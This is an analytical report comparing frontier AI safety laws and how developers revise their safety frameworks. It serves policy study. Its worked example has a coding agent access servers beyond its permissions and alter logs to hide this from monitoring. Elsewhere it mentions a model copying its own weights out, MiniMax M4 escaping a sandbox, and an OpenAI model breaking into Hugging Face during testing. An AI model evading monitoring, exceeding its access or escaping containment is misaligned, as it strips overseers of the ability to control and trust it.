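The developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These limits are stricter than Anthropic's policy on its Risk Reports, which allows redactions for reasons beyond those it lists.

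Two kinds of information go only to the state. First, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In the earlier example of a model that crosses a biological threshold on day 0, the state might therefore receive a summary by about day 90, a month before the planned release. However, the developer could argue that its biological test concerned misuse by future customers rather than internal use. It would then not have to send the state anything until it published its transparency report.

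Second, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
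- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

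Under the first item in the list, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get an annual report with anonymised totals. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. If developers report only two or three incidents a year, it may be hard to say much about them without identifying a company.

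The law partly makes up for this secrecy by protecting whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. The attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

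### Did OpenAI break SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level.

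OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but was confident that it had complied with the law.

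The Midas Project and other critics did not find the wording ambiguous. They also questioned whether OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy when it had no definitive test for it. This is the stronger objection, because even if OpenAI reads the framework correctly, its defence still depends on ruling out long-range autonomy.

Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to settle the question. If the attorney general sued, good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

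The dispute also shows a weakness in making companies obey rules they write themselves. OpenAI could be accused because its framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level of capability. A company that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards would have been much harder to accuse. But the law also made the accusation possible, because critics could compare a public framework with a public system card.

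### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York developers do not yet have to comply.

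The final text, Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by keeping an investigation open.

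| Duty | Who sees the information? | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" |
| Transparency report | Public | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Summary of internal-use risks | State only | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts |
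| Incident report | State only | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | State; it publishes a list of companies that have filed | None | Every two years, or when details change |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

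New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, to run the system. The office can write new rules, including extra requirements to publish information or to report on what happened after an incident, so it could fix some gaps without new legislation. But the Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so the office may find it harder to learn about incidents that companies don't report.

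### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

No federal statute had displaced either law by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year:

- In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
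- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws.

None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. The measures can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

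The FRONTIER Act is a more direct threat to the state rules. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that the ban would cover risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three main subjects of the California and New York laws. How much of those laws would survive could depend on what "new" means, especially for New York's law, which has not taken effect.

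In November, Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, called for a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline might then remain in force if the federal deadline were longer. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of incident.

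Officials in both states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. Davis Polk found no such federal standard in 2026.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government's arrangements with developers are voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order under which companies can give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release for risks such as cyberattacks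 and biological weapons.

Officials can learn more from early access than from a written report, since they can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's summary. The public doesn't benefit in the same way. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the companies had agreed to or whether they had complied.

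On 29 September, the White House published an accord with voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Meta and xAI have therefore made a voluntary commitment to the federal government, but the accord does not legally require them to report.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might share less with testers if it thought politicians would see an unfavourable result first.

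### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code that explains one way to comply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

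The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to give the Commission's AI Office two main documents. The first is the framework, which they must provide without redactions within five business days of confirming it. The second is a Model Report, normally due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and gives the test results behind that decision. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these to see what a score of, say, 80% means in practice, which readers of an ordinary system card often can't do.

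The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the test results and safeguards at a high level. However, a company could argue that publication is unnecessary, an option California does not give large developers.

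For incidents, the Code sets deadlines according to the harm. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
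| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. The second row covers theft of model weights, which California and New York do not require developers to report unless someone is hurt.

The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral and Canada's Cohere signed, but no Chinese, South Korean or Emirati developer in this comparison did. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

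### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules for the most powerful models start at 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's. The accompanying decree limits these rules to models that also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

A developer that meets these conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't require the developer or the ministry to publish them, so the South Korean public might learn as little about these assessments as the Chinese public learns from a registration number.

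No NAVER model is known to meet the conditions. NAVER has not published the training compute of all its models, but by a rough calculation at least one is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which NAVER released in December 2025, has 32 billion parameters, so it would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of open models typically reported using tens of trillions at most. The science ministry also said around the time the law took effect that no South Korean model had reached the threshold.

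Other parts of the Act are more likely to affect NAVER. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and have extra duties when using AI in sensitive areas such as medicine or hiring. These rules overlap with NAVER's promises to its users but don't require it to publish tests for dangerous capabilities.

The penalties are small, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. For the safety duties, the ministry would first order a developer to correct the problem and could fine it for ignoring the order.

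### The UAE

The UAE has no law that requires G42 to publish a framework, submit safety test results or report that a model has become dangerous. The country's 2024 AI charter sets out principles such as safety and transparency but is not binding. Data protection law requires companies to report some personal data breaches, which would cover a leak of customers' conversations but not a model that could help make a pathogen. The council that oversees AI policy and investment in Abu Dhabi may well receive information from G42 privately, but that is different from a public legal duty.

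G42 has reporting duties to the US government because it depends on American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced chips to G42 on condition that it meet strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements are mainly meant to protect the chips and control who uses them, so they don't fill the gap in safety reporting.

### Do these laws reach Chinese developers?

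All of the laws except the UAE's data protection rules were written with powerful AI models in mind, and none exempts a developer because its headquarters are in China. They differ in what connects a foreign company to the place:

- California defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and sets no territorial limit, although a court might require some connection with the state.
- New York covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. An API with customers there would probably qualify.
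- The EU covers any developer that places a model on its market. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, even for an open model if it poses systemic risk.
- South Korea covers conduct abroad that affects its market or users. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a local representative.

The thresholds are a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek reported that its December 2024 model, V3, used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American and South Korean ones. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may cross the EU threshold before the others. But developers who build strong models with less computing power can compete with the leaders while staying below all the thresholds.

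California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, could one day pose catastrophic risks, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The EU already has more flexibility, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities.

Enforcement would also be difficult. California could win a penalty against a company with no American office or assets but struggle to collect it. The EU could restrict the model on its market, which gives it more power over a hosted service but not over weights people have already downloaded.

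### A worked example: a model deceives its developer's monitoring

Suppose a large American developer sells a frontier model in all of these places and also uses it internally as a coding agent. On 1 March 2027, the agent accesses servers it is not allowed to use and alters its logs to hide this from monitoring software. Nobody is testing it for deception at the time. An engineer notices missing log entries on 2 March. By 5 March, investigators have enough evidence to reasonably believe that the model deceived them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A safety committee formally reaches the same conclusion on 8 March. Nobody has been hurt, and the model's weights have not left the company.

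| Law | Does the developer have to report it? | To whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | 20 March, if it "discovered" the incident on 5 March |
| New York | Yes | Department of Financial Services | 8 March |
| EU | Probably not as a serious incident, because none of the listed harms occurred | AI Office, if the developer has to update its Model Report | No fixed date for the incident |
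| South Korea | Not separately | Science ministry, as part of the safety results | No deadline for individual incidents in the Act |
| UAE | No | – | – |

California's deadline is uncertain because the law doesn't define "discovering". It would be 17 March if discovery meant finding the missing log entries and 23 March if it meant the committee's decision. New York's wording is more precise, and a developer that waited for its committee's decision before counting the 72 hours would be taking a legal risk.

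The developer must also judge whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If its investigators decide that the agent was only taking a shortcut to finish a task, they could conclude that the developer doesn't have to report it to either state. The attorney general could disagree, but would first have to learn about the case, perhaps from an employee.

Small changes in the facts make a large difference:

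- If the agent had done the same thing in a test designed to provoke deception, it would not count under this part of either state's definition.
- If it had copied its own weights to an outside server, the EU deadline would be five days after the developer learned of the breach. With discovery on 5 March, that would be 10 March.
- If it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the EU deadline would be two days, ahead of New York's 72 hours. If people's lives were still in danger, both states would require a warning within 24 hours.

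MiniMax's M4 would be a harder case under the American definition, which requires both increased risk and deception. Breaking out of a sandbox can show increased risk without any deception. M4's escape may also have done too little damage to trigger China's four-hour deadline.

In the original example, none of these laws would require the developer to make the incident public when reporting it. California and New York are both due to produce annual reports on 1 January 2028, which might include the agent's deception in an anonymised total.

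## How are frameworks changed, and how would an outsider find out?

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect. OpenAI gives itself 30 days to publish a material change to the document it wrote for legal compliance, the same limit California sets for the largest developers. NAVER has promised neither notice nor a changelog, and in its 2026 rewrite it dropped a promise of quarterly testing without mentioning the change. None of these rules stops a company from weakening a promise, as Anthropic openly did in February 2026.

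### Who approves a change, and when does the public see it?

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog. It can therefore publish a new version and apply it the same day. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons for the changes or to keep earlier versions online, only the current one.

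Anthropic does more than the clause requires. It keeps every version since 2023 on its website, and most changelog entries include some explanation. For five of the eight revisions, it has also published a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what changed in the policy since the previous report, so people who read only the reports would also learn of the changes.

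Outsiders need help tracking changes because Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 134 days after the February rewrite. Someone who read version 3.0 in March would have been three versions behind by June.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its main rules on dangerous capabilities. In May 2026, the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet the requirements of California and the EU. Seven kinds of official or team, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel, can propose changes to the new document, and the legal department runs the process. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to assess the document at least once every 12 months and to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update.

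OpenAI also sends material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". That wording doesn't clearly give either body a veto, whereas Anthropic's board must approve a change. However, OpenAI promises reasons and a yearly assessment, which are both missing from Anthropic's clause.

All twelve developers in METR's December 2025 comparison, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have some provision for updating their frameworks. METR looked for an intention to update the framework periodically and a description of how, which a developer could provide without promising advance notice or an archive. The table therefore shows the minimum under California law for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

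| Developer | How often does it review the text? | Who approves changes? | When does the public see a change? | Does it promise reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No interval in the clause | Board, after consulting the trust | By the effective date | No, only a record of the differences |
| OpenAI (compliance framework) | At least every 12 months | Legal department runs the process; board bodies oversee material changes | Within 30 days, if material | Yes, if material |
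| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (legal minimum) | At least yearly | The company decides | Within 30 days, if material | Yes, if material |
| G42 | Yearly | Not covered in its web summary | Not covered in its web summary | Not covered in its web summary |
| NAVER | No interval | Not stated for the framework itself | No promise | No promise |

NAVER's board makes the final decision on the safety matters the framework covers, so it would presumably approve a new version. But NAVER promises only to "continue to refine and advance" its approach. It could keep that promise by publishing a version 3.0 or by replacing a page of version 2.0 without announcing it.

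### The legal minimum

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer makes the first judgement about what counts as material. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, so a developer could probably comply by saying it changed a commitment because the commitment slowed its work.

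The EU's Code of Practice covers more changes but requires less public disclosure. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. As with the original framework, developers must send the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see only a summary, or nothing.

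Suppose a company bound by both the EU and California rules confirms a material change to its framework on Monday, 1 March 2027, and applies it immediately. It must send the new text to the AI Office by 8 March and, under California's rules, publish it by 31 March. For up to 30 days, the company could release a model under a revised framework that the public had not yet seen. Anthropic's own clause closes this gap by requiring it to publish changes by the date they take effect.

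xAI must follow both California's rule and the EU code's, while Meta, which refused to sign the code, must follow only California's. The Chinese, South Korean and Emirati developers in this comparison are outside the code, and none is known to have crossed California's computing threshold. NAVER and G42 promised in Seoul to explain changes in public updates, but nobody can fine them if they don't.

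Separate compliance documents make the legal minimum less clear, even for US companies. Anthropic or OpenAI could argue that California's 30-day rule applies only to the document it wrote for California. If so, a company could rewrite its more ambitious voluntary framework without having to justify the change to the state. The attorney general could reply that any document describing how a company handles catastrophic risk is a framework, whatever its title. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI had not yet published its compliance framework.

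### What NAVER changed in version 2.0

In the test version of its framework, NAVER (2024) set a goal of evaluating its frontier AI systems every three months to watch for loss of control. It would evaluate a system sooner if its performance rose sixfold within that time. NAVER suggested using computing power as a rough measure of performance, because larger systems usually perform better.

Version 2.0 contains neither the three-month interval nor the sixfold trigger. NAVER promises safety evaluations of its services, including "ongoing" ones after launch, but doesn't say how often it will run them. It says the new classification builds on "the misuse risks" in the 2024 version. It never mentions loss of control, the category the quarterly evaluations belonged to.

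NAVER also no longer names a category of AI system that it will not release. In 2024, it sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. Systems with a special purpose and a high need for safeguards were "high risk", with the instruction "Do not deploy AI systems". For the most serious category, version 2.0 instead calls for an impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards. NAVER could still refuse to launch a service, because it decides whether each one meets its safety standards.

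There are sensible reasons for much of the rewrite, and NAVER gives three:

- It is adding AI to many more of its services, and the same model can pose different risks in a shopping agent and a medical service.
- One service may now combine several models, including other companies' models, so testing each model separately could miss problems that appear only when they work together.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

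These reasons explain why NAVER added evaluations of services, but not why it stopped promising regular evaluations of models. A company that trains its own models and also combines them with others could evaluate both. NAVER might have decided that none of its models was near the frontier, or that quarterly evaluations cost too much for what they revealed. Either would be a respectable reason, but NAVER gave neither.

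The document's cover gives 7 July 2026 as the "Initial Publication Date", which is accurate for version 2.0 but doesn't help readers notice the change. The preface mentions the 2024 version, but there is no changelog, so a reader has to find the older text and compare the two.

How much outsiders lost is debatable. In 2024, NAVER did not promise to publish the results of its quarterly evaluations, so outsiders could not easily check whether it ran them. But a journalist could have asked NAVER when it last ran one, and pointed out a breach if that was more than three months ago. Under version 2.0, NAVER would not be in breach whatever date it gave.

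Anthropic's first policy also promised evaluations at three-month intervals, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest ones three days late. It then switched to evaluating after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). According to its changelog, the three-month deadline had led teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly or improved their methods.

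This change also weakened the schedule, and it came just after Anthropic had missed the old deadline. Outsiders knew about the missed deadline only because Anthropic disclosed it. Readers could see the old interval, the new one and the reason for the change, and could argue that Anthropic should have hired more testers instead.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels", a much more important change than removing a testing schedule. That commitment appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and dated back to the first version. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment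 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations.

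Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace all its researchers, and it can't make a strong argument that a hostile state would be unable to steal it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until the safeguards were adequate. Under the current policy, its obligations depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
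- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it must do at least as much to reduce risk as they do, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to delay. It could go ahead and explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

The last situation matters most, because companies are under the greatest pressure not to wait when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any situation, but this does not commit it to pausing.

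### How Anthropic explained the change, and what critics said

Anthropic published an explanation on the day version 3.0 took effect. The company credited the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and with encouraging competitors to adopt similar frameworks, and then described three problems.

Capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

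Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous. It found instead that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

Finally, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, said that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that defining its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

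An argument about competition underlies these problems. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument has some force, because a promise that a company expects to break is worth little and may be worse than none if officials rely on it. But any leading developer, not just Anthropic, could use the same argument to justify continuing, and if they all did, none would stop. The old promise was valuable partly because it applied regardless of what other developers did.

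The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions, and identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, renewed the criticism in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his complaints, including the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objected that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework, which had no binding provisions on internal use.

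Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly and at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended both the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier, and pointed to sacrifices it had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and strictly filtering biological requests.

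His reply is a reasonable defence of the company's strategy, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about reliance, because anyone who planned around Anthropic's promises is left uncertain whether they will change. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so people had some warning. The complaint would be easier to answer if the company had to publish any weakened commitment some months before it took effect, so that employees, customers and officials had time to respond.

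### The two changes side by side

| | NAVER, July 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old promise | Evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| New promise | Evaluate services, with no set interval | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Did the company disclose that the old promise had gone? | No | Yes |
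| What did it give reasons for? | Moving from models to services | Dropping the promise |
| Changelog | None | A short entry with a link to the explanation |
| Marked-up comparison with the old text | None | None |

Anthropic was far more open about its change than NAVER was, but the promise it gave up was also far more important. Anthropic handled its amendment better, though NAVER's may have done less damage, and it would be a mistake to treat either judgement as a substitute for the other.

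Even Anthropic's disclosure was incomplete. Its changelog describes the move to version 2.0 under eleven headings but calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation, which covers the main ideas but doesn't list everything Anthropic removed. A reader who wants to know what happened to a smaller commitment, such as the promise to tell the US government about certain models, has to compare the old and new texts.

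A company's own labels can also mislead. In May 2025, Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. Under the amended footnote, Anthropic no longer had to protect its more dangerous models against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access. Its main reason was that misuse of these models was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards than from theft. Anthropic first activated the security standard for these models that same month, so a reader who skipped "minor" updates would have missed that the standard had been weakened around the time it was first applied.

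### OpenAI's 2025 update and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Under the original version, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the update allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also removed political manipulation from the framework and chose to handle that risk through its terms of service and monitoring.

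An appendix to the updated framework summarises the changes but omits some of them. A partial changelog can be more misleading than none, because readers who trust it are less likely to compare the versions themselves.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework before it had a new text to publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer considered the framework suitable for the systems it was building, since most of it dated from December 2023. OpenAI had just found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force.

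Announcing a rewrite early lets outsiders save the old text and argue for particular changes before the company decides what to change. Neither Anthropic's clause nor California's rule gives them that chance. But OpenAI had not committed to any particular change, and it had a strong incentive to revise the critical threshold, because Astra had just become the first model to reach it.

OpenAI's practice was already stricter than its framework required. From August, it required constant automated monitoring during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored this way because OpenAI had underestimated it. A company can add rules like this outside its framework, and later relax them, without amending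 the framework.

### G42, DeepSeek and the Shanghai framework

G42 promises to review its framework annually, but showed no public sign of revising it in the first year. METR's December 2025 list gives version numbers for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks but none for G42's. In February 2026, a year after publication, G42's web summary had no version number or changelog. It still included the line that the framework "will be rolled out in three phases", although the first two phases should have ended by then.

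The review may have taken place and led to no changes, but outsiders can't tell whether it happened or was forgotten. A dated line on the page, such as "reviewed in February 2026, no changes", would have shown that it took place.

DeepSeek's policy is two days old, so it has no history of amendments. Future changes will be hard to follow for two reasons. First, DeepSeek has published a summary of an internal framework, and it could change the internal rules without changing the summary. Second, its red lines refer to categories in the Shanghai framework. If the Shanghai framework redefines a category, the meaning of DeepSeek's policy could change even though its text stays the same, unless DeepSeek has committed to a particular version of that framework.

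The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI number the versions of their framework, so readers can at least tell that something has changed. Version 1.0 appeared in July 2025, and version 2.0 had replaced it by December 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, appeared in February 2026 and is a report on applying the framework. Someone who saw only its similar title and version number might wrongly conclude that the rules had changed.

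The laboratory uses this framework to examine other developers' models, so weakening its rules could affect several companies at once. A higher threshold would make the same models look safer. Anyone comparing test results from different years would need to know which version the testers used before concluding that models had become less dangerous.

### How to find an unannounced edit

An outsider can detect a silent edit only with a copy of the earlier text. The method is simple:

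1. Save the framework and the web page that links to it, and record the date and time. Public web archives may already hold older copies.
2. Compute a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one comma produces a different string. If the hashes of two copies match, the files are, for practical purposes, identical.
3. If the hashes differ, use a program to mark the words that someone has added or removed.
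4. Read the marked passages and decide whether any promise has changed.

The last step takes most of the judgement. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracking service, applies this method to OpenAI's web pages. In July 2026, it found that OpenAI had changed one sentence on the page for the Frontier Governance Framework, replacing a link to an article about teenagers and AI with a link to one about long-running models. Three weeks later, it found another swap of featured articles. ConductAtlas described both as updates to the framework, but neither changed a rule.

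These alerts also show that such a tracker can miss changes to the framework itself. ConductAtlas counted eight sentences on the page before and after each edit, but the framework is a separate document of at least 20 pages. OpenAI could have rewritten a section of it without changing any of the eight sentences, so anyone who wants to track the promises has to save the document as well as the page.

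Some edits made safety documents harder for new readers to find. In August, around the time OpenAI announced the rewrite, ConductAtlas detected that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page and removed the April 2025 Preparedness Framework from the featured resources. In September, ConductAtlas found that links to several system cards had disappeared from the same page and that OpenAI had added a "Load more" button. The cards may simply have moved behind the button. These alerts don't show that OpenAI deleted a document or weakened a promise.

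A tracker can establish only that a change happened between two saved copies. ConductAtlas compared the August version of the safety page with a copy from 2 June, so OpenAI could have made the change at any time in those eleven weeks. Daily copies would have narrowed the window to a single day. An outsider may need that precision to tell whether a company edited a rule before or after releasing a model that would have broken it.

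The date printed on a page is a poor guide to when a framework changed. Anthropic's policy page was "last updated" on 2 December 2026, but the current version of the policy had been in force since July. A company can also edit a document and leave the old date in place.

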